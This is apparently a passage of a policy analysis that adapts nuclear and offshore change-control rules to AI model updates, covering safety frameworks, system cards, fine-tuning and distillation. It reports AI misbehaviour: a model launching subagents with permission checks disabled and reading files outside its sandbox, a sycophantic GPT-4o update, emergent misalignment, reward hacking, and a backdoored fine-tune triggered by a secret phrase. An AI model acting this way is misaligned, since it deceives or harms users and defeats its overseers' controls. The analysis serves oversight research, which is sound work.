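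OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The month before, an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A trigger tied to public release would not have applied before the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accordingly describes work on safeguards at every stage of training.

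By November OpenAI had added triggers that depend on who can use a model. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model starts in research, where it runs in isolated environments. It needs a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before outsiders can use it. Licence Condition 22 similarly lets ONR require its consent before a modification moves to the next stage, but OpenAI's reviewers are internal. The company has also introduced "safety cases", which share at least their name with the offshore documents, but it doesn't need a regulator to accept them.

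### Effective compute and months of fine-tuning

Older company policies had numerical triggers. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, whichever came first. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training method. If a developer uses three times as much computing and its algorithms are three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

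Anthropic's original 2023 policy set the interval at three months rather than six. The company lengthened it because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It also admitted missing the three-month deadline once, by three days (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had two similar triggers: a sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 revision replaced them with regular evaluation of the company's most powerful models and of any that might show an exceptional increase in capability.

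The time limit in these policies was a useful addition to the compute multiple because it caught small updates that added up over time but that no single measurement of compute would have flagged. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports now serve that purpose, and a judgement about whether a model is "significantly more capable" has replaced the fourfold compute threshold. Nobody can check that judgement in the way an outsider could in principle have checked a fourfold rise in compute, if the company had disclosed it.

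Anthropic had other reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the earlier version, reaching a capability threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports the argument that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The same problem would affect any self-applied trigger that leads to a long delay. Reactor licensees also have this incentive, which is one reason NRC inspectors sample the changes that licensees did not submit.

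### Which changes the triggers cover

Under these rules, the only parties outside the company that must consent to an update before it takes effect are the European certifiers of certain high-risk products. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would let regulators block a model's commercial release, training or internal use if they found the risks unacceptable. Developers would have to assess the risks before training or internal deployment began. Anthropic says it already examines significant advances in its algorithms before using them in training, which is earlier than any trigger now in law.

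In the table, "named" means that the rule or its official examples mention the kind of change. "Possible" means that the change could meet a more general test if its effects were large enough. "Doubtful" means that the rule's wording fits the change poorly.

| Rule | Fine-tuning | Distillation | System-prompt edit | New tools or scaffolding | More inference-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
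| EU substantial modification (high-risk systems only) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| EU one-third rule (outside modifiers only) | Named | Possible, if the smaller model is itself a modified version of an existing one | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Named | Possible | Possible | Named | Named |
| California's SB 53 | Possible | Possible | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
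| Anthropic's off-cycle analysis | Possible | Possible | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's framework | Named | Named | Possible | Named | Possible |

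## Describing the approved AI system and restating the tests for it

Apart from the certificates for some high-risk European products, none of these rules starts from a system description approved by someone outside the company. The nuclear and offshore tests both need such a description, detailed enough for an engineer to identify which of its statements a proposed update would make false.

### What a baseline would record

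The first entries would be the exact versions of the weights, system prompt, safeguards, tools and scaffolding, and the permitted range of inference-time compute. Product names are too coarse because they stay the same through many edits. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would let the regulator identify the weights without holding a copy.

The other entries would record what the approval relied on:

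- the permitted uses, and who gets the model with which safeguards
- the harms that the developer analysed
- the capability limits, meaning the dangerous things that the developer claims the model can't do well enough to matter
- each safeguard, with its failure rate in tests
- the test methods, including how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities

Testers' effort can greatly change a result. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks in one attempt without tools, and 50 per cent in ten attempts with a code interpreter. If the baseline includes only the 20 per cent figure, a later tester who allows ten attempts and a code interpreter will report a large rise in capability even if the model hasn't changed.

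The EU AI Act will require a small part of this for high-risk systems. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on documenting fine-tuned models, the provider must state in the instructions for use the accuracy it has tested and the accuracy users can expect. The technical documentation must also describe any changes the provider has already planned. The Act does not explicitly require the provider to state how often those future versions will fail.

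The baseline should also include the developer's rule for when to retest, because developers sometimes revise these rules without saying so. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, compared old and new versions with the companies' announcements. Anthropic announced its new schedule of Risk Reports in a post, but did not disclose there that it had dropped a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for retesting. Another developer replaced a performance-based trigger and disclosed the change in its press release.

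### What one system card contains

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a "system card" describing its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two products have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

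| Baseline entry | In the card | What a screening would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions | Which of the two products each test used, and whether testers had the "final" snapshot of the model or an earlier one | Identifiers for the snapshots and classifiers; no section is devoted to the system prompts, tools or scaffolding in Anthropic's own products |
| Uses and access | General access to Fable 5.1, and verification programmes for Mythos 5.1 | The version of the usage policy in force, which is a separate document |
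| Harms analysed | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, misaligned behaviour, automated research, influence campaigns and others | The fuller analysis in Anthropic's August Risk Report |
| Capability limits | A finding that the model falls short of "CB-2", the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | A more measurable definition, since the finding depends heavily on judgement |
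| Safeguard performance | Sections on the coverage and robustness of the cyber safeguards | An equivalent section for the biological classifiers, for which the card refers to the Risk Report |
| Test methods | The tools that testers had, the scales they used and many of the scores | Full descriptions of the automated virology tests, which are in earlier cards |

The card covers most subjects a baseline needs, but an engineer would have to assemble the baseline from several documents that Anthropic updates at different times.

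The people who tested for biological risk generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot instead of the released model. Anthropic had not trained this snapshot to refuse, and the testers ran it with extended thinking, web search and research tools. This is sensible because refusals would hide what the model can do. But even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, and the card's only support for treating it as representative of the final model is Anthropic's judgement. A baseline would have to record both versions and the evidence for treating them as equivalent.

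Developers also correct their cards. In June, Anthropic (2026) amended its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body. It also withdrew its description of a grading change that it had not yet made when it produced the published scores. Anthropic listed both corrections in a changelog, as a baseline would require. An engineer using the original card could have compared a new model against the wrong risk level or test.

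Some entries depend on other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, noted that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. By 1 September, Anthropic was describing alignment risk as low rather than very low, because incidents in cyber evaluations had made the company less certain. If a baseline relies on another model's rating, it should include a note of this, or nobody may think to revisit the baseline when that rating changes.

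### Published proposals for controlling AI changes

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers and researchers have made only limited use of established risk-management methods in frontier AI. Still, several proposals address updates, mostly by adapting the safety case.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches the most specific trigger. Its hypothetical developer argues that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, allowing for a year of expected gains from better scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training of up to about 10 per cent of the original compute. Once the model has used up these buffers, the developer must write a new safety case. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the training buffer would be 10^25, less than a third of what the EU allows an outside modifier. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, it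 would also apply to the original developer.

The scaffolding buffer is harder to apply because progress may be faster than the developer expected, and the developer would have to keep testing to notice. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim it would be sufficient. They favour safety cases because a written argument exposes assumptions that a list of tests leaves implicit, though they acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

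Cârlan and colleagues would connect the safety case to live measurements. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, this "dynamic" safety case attaches indicators to individual claims, and partly automated software helps the developer revise the case when the system changes. If the developer claims that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of certain requests and the measured rate falls to 96 per cent, the developer has to revise the argument. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and propose standard templates, a checking tool for government assurance bodies or accredited third parties, and a registry of validated versions. They propose these mainly because manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas a company that builds on somebody else's AI model may find that the model has changed without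 notice.

Live indicators would help a regulator find out that an approved argument no longer holds, but they would not determine whether the developer may keep operating in the meantime.

A proposal for AI used by American government agencies comes closest to HSE's wording. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) would have courts and agencies look for a "material model change", an update that significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people affected. The agency would then have to update its file on the system, give notice and explain the expected impact. This is lighter than regulation 24 because the agency does not need anyone's acceptance. But the paper argues that if an update in effect changes the legal standard the agency applies, the agency has amended its rule and must follow the ordinary procedure for doing so.

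*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) concerns changes too small to trigger a new assessment under the EU's AI Act. An update may keep a diagnostic system within its approved limits but change how it behaves for some patients, and this may mislead a doctor who has learned when to trust the system. The paper proposes thresholds for telling users about such changes, because notifying them of every update would overload them.

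Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) make a narrower proposal about coding agents in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They argue that companies schedule reassessments mainly around training, so nobody re-examines an agent that rewrites its own scaffolding between assessments. In one of their examples, an agent writes and keeps a script for isolating tests, which lets it check repairs it could not check before, even though its weights have not changed. The criticism fits Anthropic's policy better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's names some agentic systems among the deployments it covers.

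It is not yet known whether such rewriting extends an agent's abilities much. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, but have not run, an experiment that would hold the model fixed, add scaffolding one piece at a time and count how many tasks the agent can solve at all. In the 401 AI-assisted programming sessions they studied, the amount of code changed tended to shrink as a session went on. The same happened in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools, so the data cannot show that fixed scaffolding was the cause.

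*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, possibly as a nuclear-style safety case, and eventually perhaps obtain approval before training. These requirements would cover a major retraining but would not help decide which smaller changes also need approval.

### The eight nuclear criteria, restated for AI

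None of these proposals works through the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 or converts regulation 24 into a test for AI updates. The wording in the next table is therefore new, and no regulator has adopted it. "Safeguard" replaces the nuclear rule's "equipment important to safety". The examples are hypothetical.

| Criterion | The developer needs consent if the change would | Example |
|---|---|---|
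| (i) | Make a harm analysed in the baseline more than minimally more frequent | Users succeed more often in using the model for fraud |
| (ii) | Make a safeguard more than minimally more likely to fail | A classifier misses more dangerous requests |
| (iii) | Make an analysed harm more than minimally worse when it happens | An agent that could damage one customer's records can now damage everyone's |
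| (iv) | Make the results of a safeguard failure more than minimally worse | A stronger model gives better help to a user who gets past the classifier |
| (v) | Create the possibility of a kind of harm that the baseline did not analyse | A chatbot assessed only for harmful text gains a tool for making payments |
| (vi) | Create the possibility of a safeguard failure with a result that the baseline did not analyse | The baseline assumes that a permission check may miss single actions, but an agent starts copies of itself with the check switched off |
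| (vii) | Exceed or alter a capability limit on which the approval rests | The model reaches CB-2, or the developer redefines CB-2 |
| (viii) | Depart from a test method described in the baseline | The developer changes the grading software or allows testers fewer attempts |

Criterion (iv) covers an effect that a developer could miss by testing only its safeguards. Even if a new model gets past an unchanged classifier no more often than the old one did, each failure could be more serious because the new model has more knowledge. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found very rare cases similar to the example for criterion (vi), in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with permission checks disabled.

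Criterion (vii) is the loosest match. A reactor's barriers are physical, and their design limits are usually figures such as a maximum pressure. A capability limit serves a similar purpose only where the developer argues that the model can't cause the harm, as with CB-2. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as already able to help people make known weapons (CB-1), and relies on classifiers and access controls to keep the risk low. For that harm, the limit would have to be something like a maximum rate at which the classifiers may miss dangerous requests.

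AI developers sometimes alter their own capability limits. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered a model that could significantly help people who wanted to make such weapons, and the new one covers only a model that can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy and a clarification in the system card. Mowshowitz considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross. Under criterion (vii), Anthropic could have argued for the new definition before the regulator but could not have adopted it alone.

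The September card contains a good example for criterion (viii). Anthropic had updated the software for a virology test so that it would support newer models' thinking and effort settings. The card gives these scores:

| Model | Old version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

On the updated test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.01 below Mythos 5. Comparing Mythos 5.1's score with Mythos 5's result on the old test would instead show a rise of 0.02. The update also reversed the order of the two earlier models. Anthropic considers the differences between the two versions of the test too small to matter for its CB-1 judgement, which is reasonable, since all these scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.221. It also reported both results for the earlier models, without which nobody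 outside the company could have checked those differences.

The American rule also covers experiments. Under the eCFR text, a licensee must apply the same criteria before using equipment outside the bounds described in the safety analysis report. For AI, that would include running a model without its usual safeguards to see what it can do. Such tests carry some risk. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

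All eight criteria depend on a baseline that lists particular accidents. *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that the criteria may be hard to apply to newer reactors whose approval relies more on a probabilistic risk assessment. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if its safety case made a single claim about overall risk. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for instance, the developer argues that the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. The natural test of an update would then be whether that claim is still true.

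### The offshore test, restated for AI

Applied to AI, HSE's test would make a change material if it is likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the argument that the system is safe enough. Under the official guidance that OEUK quotes, a change is also material if it calls for a review of the main hazard controls, which for AI are the safeguards.

Most of HSE's examples have a counterpart:

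| Offshore example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| More oil and gas on the installation | More dangerous ability in the model |
| A new type of combined operation | A connection to agents that another company runs |
| New operational risk controls | A new classifier or monitoring system |
| A major change of contractor | A new supplier of safeguards or scaffolding |
| Use beyond the original design life | Keeping a model in service after new scaffolding has made its tests out of date |

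To compare the two tests, suppose a regulator had approved Fable 5 and Anthropic now wanted to replace it with Fable 5.1. According to the card, the new safeguards aim to block the same risky exchanges as the old ones, except that they let every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Under criterion (i), Anthropic would have to judge whether this caused more than a minimal increase in the frequency of cyber attacks. It could not rely on Opus 5 already allowing such searches, because the comparison is with Fable 5.

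Under the offshore test, the answer would depend on the argument in the accepted safety case. If the argument was that ordinary users could not get help finding vulnerabilities, the change would clearly be material. If it was only that they could not get working attack code, Anthropic could claim that the basis for acceptance still held. The regulator might reply that Fable 5.1 is also better at cyber tasks, so the old argument needs to be reassessed.

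### Whether anyone can trace a change to the weights

The main objection to either test is that a weight change, unlike a plant change, can't be traced to a function. An engineer who replaces a valve can look up what it does and follow the effects. A developer who fine-tunes a model on legal contracts adjusts weights that may also affect its answers about chemistry, and nobody can tell from the weights which answers will change. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments based on understanding each component cannot fully apply to large neural networks. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that even after an update, experts may be unable to explain why the new version answers the same question differently.

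The effects of a change to a plant are harder to trace than the objection suggests. Edison's engineers knew what the anti-vibration bars at San Onofre were for but misjudged whether they would work. Still, a reactor engineer can usually rule out effects on most of the plant, while an AI developer can rule out very little before testing.

This is mainly a problem for screening, where an engineer has to rule out adverse effects before any detailed evaluation. The eight criteria concern results, such as how often a safeguard fails, and testers can measure many of those without knowing which weights caused them. The best reply to the objection is therefore that developers should never screen out a weight change, however small, and should evaluate each one against all eight criteria.

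That would be expensive. American reactor licensees can manage because nearly all their proposed changes are screened out of full evaluation. Suppose a developer updates a model's weights every week and each full evaluation takes two weeks. It would need 104 weeks of testing a year, enough to keep two teams working continuously. If it also had to evaluate every customer's fine-tuned version, it probably could not offer fine-tuning without some kind of group approval.

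The most informative tests are also the hardest to repeat. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used panels of weapons and virology experts, and an exercise in which five PhD biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours. The company says it may omit such trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. A developer required to evaluate every update would probably rely on automated tests instead, some of which are weak. Anthropic plans to stop using one that checks whether a model can evade DNA-screening systems, because it doubts that a high score means the resulting design would work.

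Full evaluation would not completely answer the objection either. Under criterion (v), the developer has to consider harms that the baseline did not analyse, but the developer's tests mostly look for harms that somebody has already thought of. On a strict reading, almost any weight change creates the possibility of a new harm, so almost every update would need consent. The NRC had a similar problem with shared software faults, and accepted evidence that such a fault was sufficiently unlikely.

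An AI developer could offer comparable evidence by showing that the training data was narrow, comparing the old and new versions on a large sample of ordinary requests, and releasing the update to a few users first. Ferrario and Hatherley also mention "update compatibility", which means constraining an update so that the system behaves as before where continuity matters. This evidence would be fairly persuasive for a small correction to a model that has been in use for months, but much less so for a new model with no operating record.

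Changes to other parts can be hard to trace as well. Lee and colleagues argue that prompts, tools and the information supplied to a model affect its behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess the model's safety separately from them. An engineer can at least read an edited prompt, but may still have to run the system to see how the edit changes its behaviour.

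## Fine-tuning and distillation

Since 2023, researchers have compared many models before and after fine-tuning, and some found large changes in behaviour after very little training.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either method can adjust every weight. A cheaper technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition made from two thin matrices, A and B:

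W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the addition can be, and α sets its strength. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 addition has 64,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million. Most of the experiments below used LoRA, and some of their results depend on the rank.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They then gave each model 330 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows how often replies got the worst grade.

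| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The same model has two starting rates because the researchers used a different system prompt with each collection. In further tests on Llama-2, training in larger or noisier steps generally did more damage. Adding refusal examples to the Alpaca data only partly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 500 examples the rate was 19.7 per cent, still more than three times the original, and 1,000 did not lower it further. Removing the refusals deliberately took far less data. Qi and colleagues did it with ten examples, for under $0.20.

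Both models are now obsolete, but later ones have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced safety more. Its training method, which protects the internal features that produce refusals, preserved much more of the models' safety and kept their maths scores competitive. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites cases in which 100 harmless examples caused most of the loss of safety. It argues that the training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns harmful requests into refusals, which would also explain why developers can restore the refusals.

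### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a different effect, emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. After this training, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Matched training on secure code did not have this effect.

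Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each, they generated 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers produced broad misalignment in every field, and training on correct ones did not. When a user needed money, one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice told them to rob a bank. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning also produced the effect. In health, misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the answers were wrong, while in code it took 75 per cent.

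How badly a model misbehaves depends heavily on which model it is. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets with the same settings, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items outside the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse. If a model deceived users in 20 per cent of answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift would be

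(0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.5.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. These figures come from a single training run for each combination. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so part of its shift may reflect reduced competence. Qwen may have shifted so little because LoRA was applied to fewer of its internal parts than in the other models.

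For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on good answers to the same prompts, and its behaviour hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the 2023 results. The most likely explanation is that these answers were written or chosen to be well aligned, whereas nobody had selected Alpaca's answers for alignment, but the models and training settings also differed.

Most studies measure emergent misalignment with a single score on eight questions from Betley and colleagues. After training on insecure code, the eight open-weight models averaged a score of zero on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination on Domingues and colleagues' wider test. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer whose baseline recorded only the single score could therefore approve a fine-tune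 that had changed the model's behaviour considerably.

Refusal tests can also miss the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave a misaligned model a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The model's responses to harmful questions had changed little, but it was giving harmful answers to innocent ones. Checking a fine-tune therefore requires testing it with both kinds of question.

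### Explanations and doubts

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to "persona" features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a type of character. They found a feature for a toxic character that was active in every misaligned model they examined, and they could raise or lower misalignment by strengthening or suppressing it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and linked them to web documents about villains and domination. On this account, the narrow training amplifies something the model had already learned from its original data.

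If that is right, developers might get some warning. The toxic feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. Developers could eventually use such predictions to screen models, but nobody has shown that they work well enough to rule out harm.

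The explanation is still disputed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that work of this kind relies on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. Rao and colleagues question how robust the effect is. They trained one model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to fix the model and protect it from the next round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick fix, in which 120 examples of sound code reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent. A developer that relied on such a fix would need to check that it lasted through the next update.

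Most of these experiments used data that researchers had deliberately filled with bad answers. With ordinary human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. But training can also reward bad behaviour by accident, when a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task. In 2025, Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from this kind of accidental reward in its production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

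### How little computing it takes

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose that a model with 100 billion weights took 10^25 operations to train, and that somebody fine-tunes it once on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. That is 3 million tokens, so the fine-tune takes

6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^6 = 1.8 × 10^18 operations,

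or about one part in 5.6 million of the original training. The model is invented, but the number of examples is the number that misaligned GPT-4o. It would take nearly two million such fine-tunes to reach the EU's one-third threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists such cheap but risky modifications as a drawback of compute triggers.

More training does not reliably cause more harm either. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code, using LoRA adapters of increasing rank. As the rank rose, misalignment in the model's coherent prose answers fell from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent. The larger adapters changed more of the model but mostly taught it to write insecure code, leaving its wider behaviour closer to normal.

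Compute is a better guide to gains in capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could keep a model just below a legal compute threshold, then fine-tune it to match the abilities of a model above the threshold. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning enhances a model's existing mechanisms more than it alters them. The persona results are consistent with that, but they also show that amplifying an existing mechanism can be enough to make a model dangerous.

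### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI learned how much an ordinary update could change a model's behaviour when it released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

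OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had combined several adjustments to the model's later training, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

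The combined model did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in live use. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

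An engineer using the American reactor rule could have made a similar mistake by screening out each adjustment separately because each looked beneficial. But adjustments to the same set of weights should count as linked changes, so the evaluation has to cover the combined model.

It is less clear that a regulator would have stopped the update. OpenAI expected it to be "fairly subtle", so it might not have thought the update needed consent. If it had applied, the regulator would have received the same favourable test results. As at San Onofre, the best chance of catching the fault was for somebody with the power to refuse the change to take the staff's unease seriously. Even then, the regulator would have had to decide how much sycophancy was too much, because existing models were already somewhat sycophantic. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had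 no easy fix.

### Fine-tuning under the nuclear criteria

If a regulator had approved each of these models beforehand, the restated nuclear criteria would have given the following results.

| Fine-tune | Criteria met | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca | (ii) | Refusals failed nearly six times as often, and the nuclear guidelines treat anything above a factor of two as more than minimal |
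| GPT-4o on insecure code | (i) or (v) | Malicious advice became more common; (v) applies if the baseline had not analysed it |
| The April 2025 update to GPT-4o | (i) or (v) | The same choice, for sycophancy |
| A model trained on expert biology (hypothetical) | (iv), perhaps (vii) | Each failure of a safeguard would give a malicious user better help, and the model might exceed a capability limit |
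| A model trained on good answers, as in Domingues and colleagues' controls | Probably none | The measured behaviours hardly changed |

The offshore test would probably treat the first two as material if the accepted safety case relied on the model's own refusals and good conduct. If the safety case relied mainly on a classifier outside the model, the developer could argue that the basis for acceptance still held. That argument is weaker under the nuclear approach, because reactor licensees need approval for changes that reduce redundancy, and a system with weakened refusals has lost one of its two protections even if the classifier is intact.

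A fine-tune is most likely to stay below the criteria when someone has checked the training answers, the same training method has been used on the starting model before without problems, and tests of refusals and wider behaviour show no change. Those tests must be sensitive enough to detect a change that matters. Customers' fine-tunes are harder to clear this way because a customer may be trying to defeat the test. Qi and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests only if they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2 per cent in the standard test and 63.3 per cent with the phrase.

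An opponent of requiring consent for every fine-tune could cite many of the same studies. Broad misalignment arises mainly from training on wrong or malicious answers, and control models trained on good answers barely changed. Cheap automated tests can detect lost refusals, and a developer could run them long before a regulator had read an application. Requiring consent would also delay the fine-tunes that make a model safer. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had needed the three months' notice that British offshore operators give, reviewing them in sequence would have taken 15 months.

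These are strong arguments against a blanket requirement for consent, but they depend on developers testing for the right things. OpenAI tested its April update extensively and still missed the fault. The reassuring controls also used answers known to be good, whereas a company that trains a model on its old customer emails may not know what those emails contain. The evidence for testing every fine-tune is much stronger than the evidence for sending every one to a regulator.

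### Whether a distilled model is a changed plant or a new one

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. In the older form, according to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), the developer trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible outputs. The student may be an existing model or start from random weights.

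Edison's new steam generators at San Onofre had a different design, but they counted as a change to a licensed plant because they did the same job in the same place. A second reactor built from the same drawings would have needed its own licence. By the same reasoning, a student model that replaces its teacher in an approved system, with the same users and classifiers, is a change to that system. A student sold separately, for instance to run on phones without the developer's classifiers, is a new system and has no accepted baseline.

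A developer that treats a distilled model (the student) as a change to its teacher must still do most of the testing. The baseline's list of harms, capability limits and test methods still apply, but the teacher's scores do not, because the student usually has entirely different weights. OpenAI presumes that a model distilled from one below its High threshold needs no further safeguards. This is reasonable for capability if the student is weaker than its teacher, but it is a poor basis for predicting how the student will behave.

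The approved model can also be the student, since a developer might train it on answers from a stronger, unreleased model. The approved model would then gain abilities that its baseline never covered, which could meet criteria (iv) and (vii).

### What passes from teacher to student

Skills pass from teacher to student more predictably than other behaviour does. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models:

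| Measure | Ordinary models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers to harmless prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers to harmless prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Leaks in one test that tried to extract private information | 96.5% | 49.7% |

Toxicity rose a little, stereotyping more than doubled and privacy improved. A single safety score would average these changes together.

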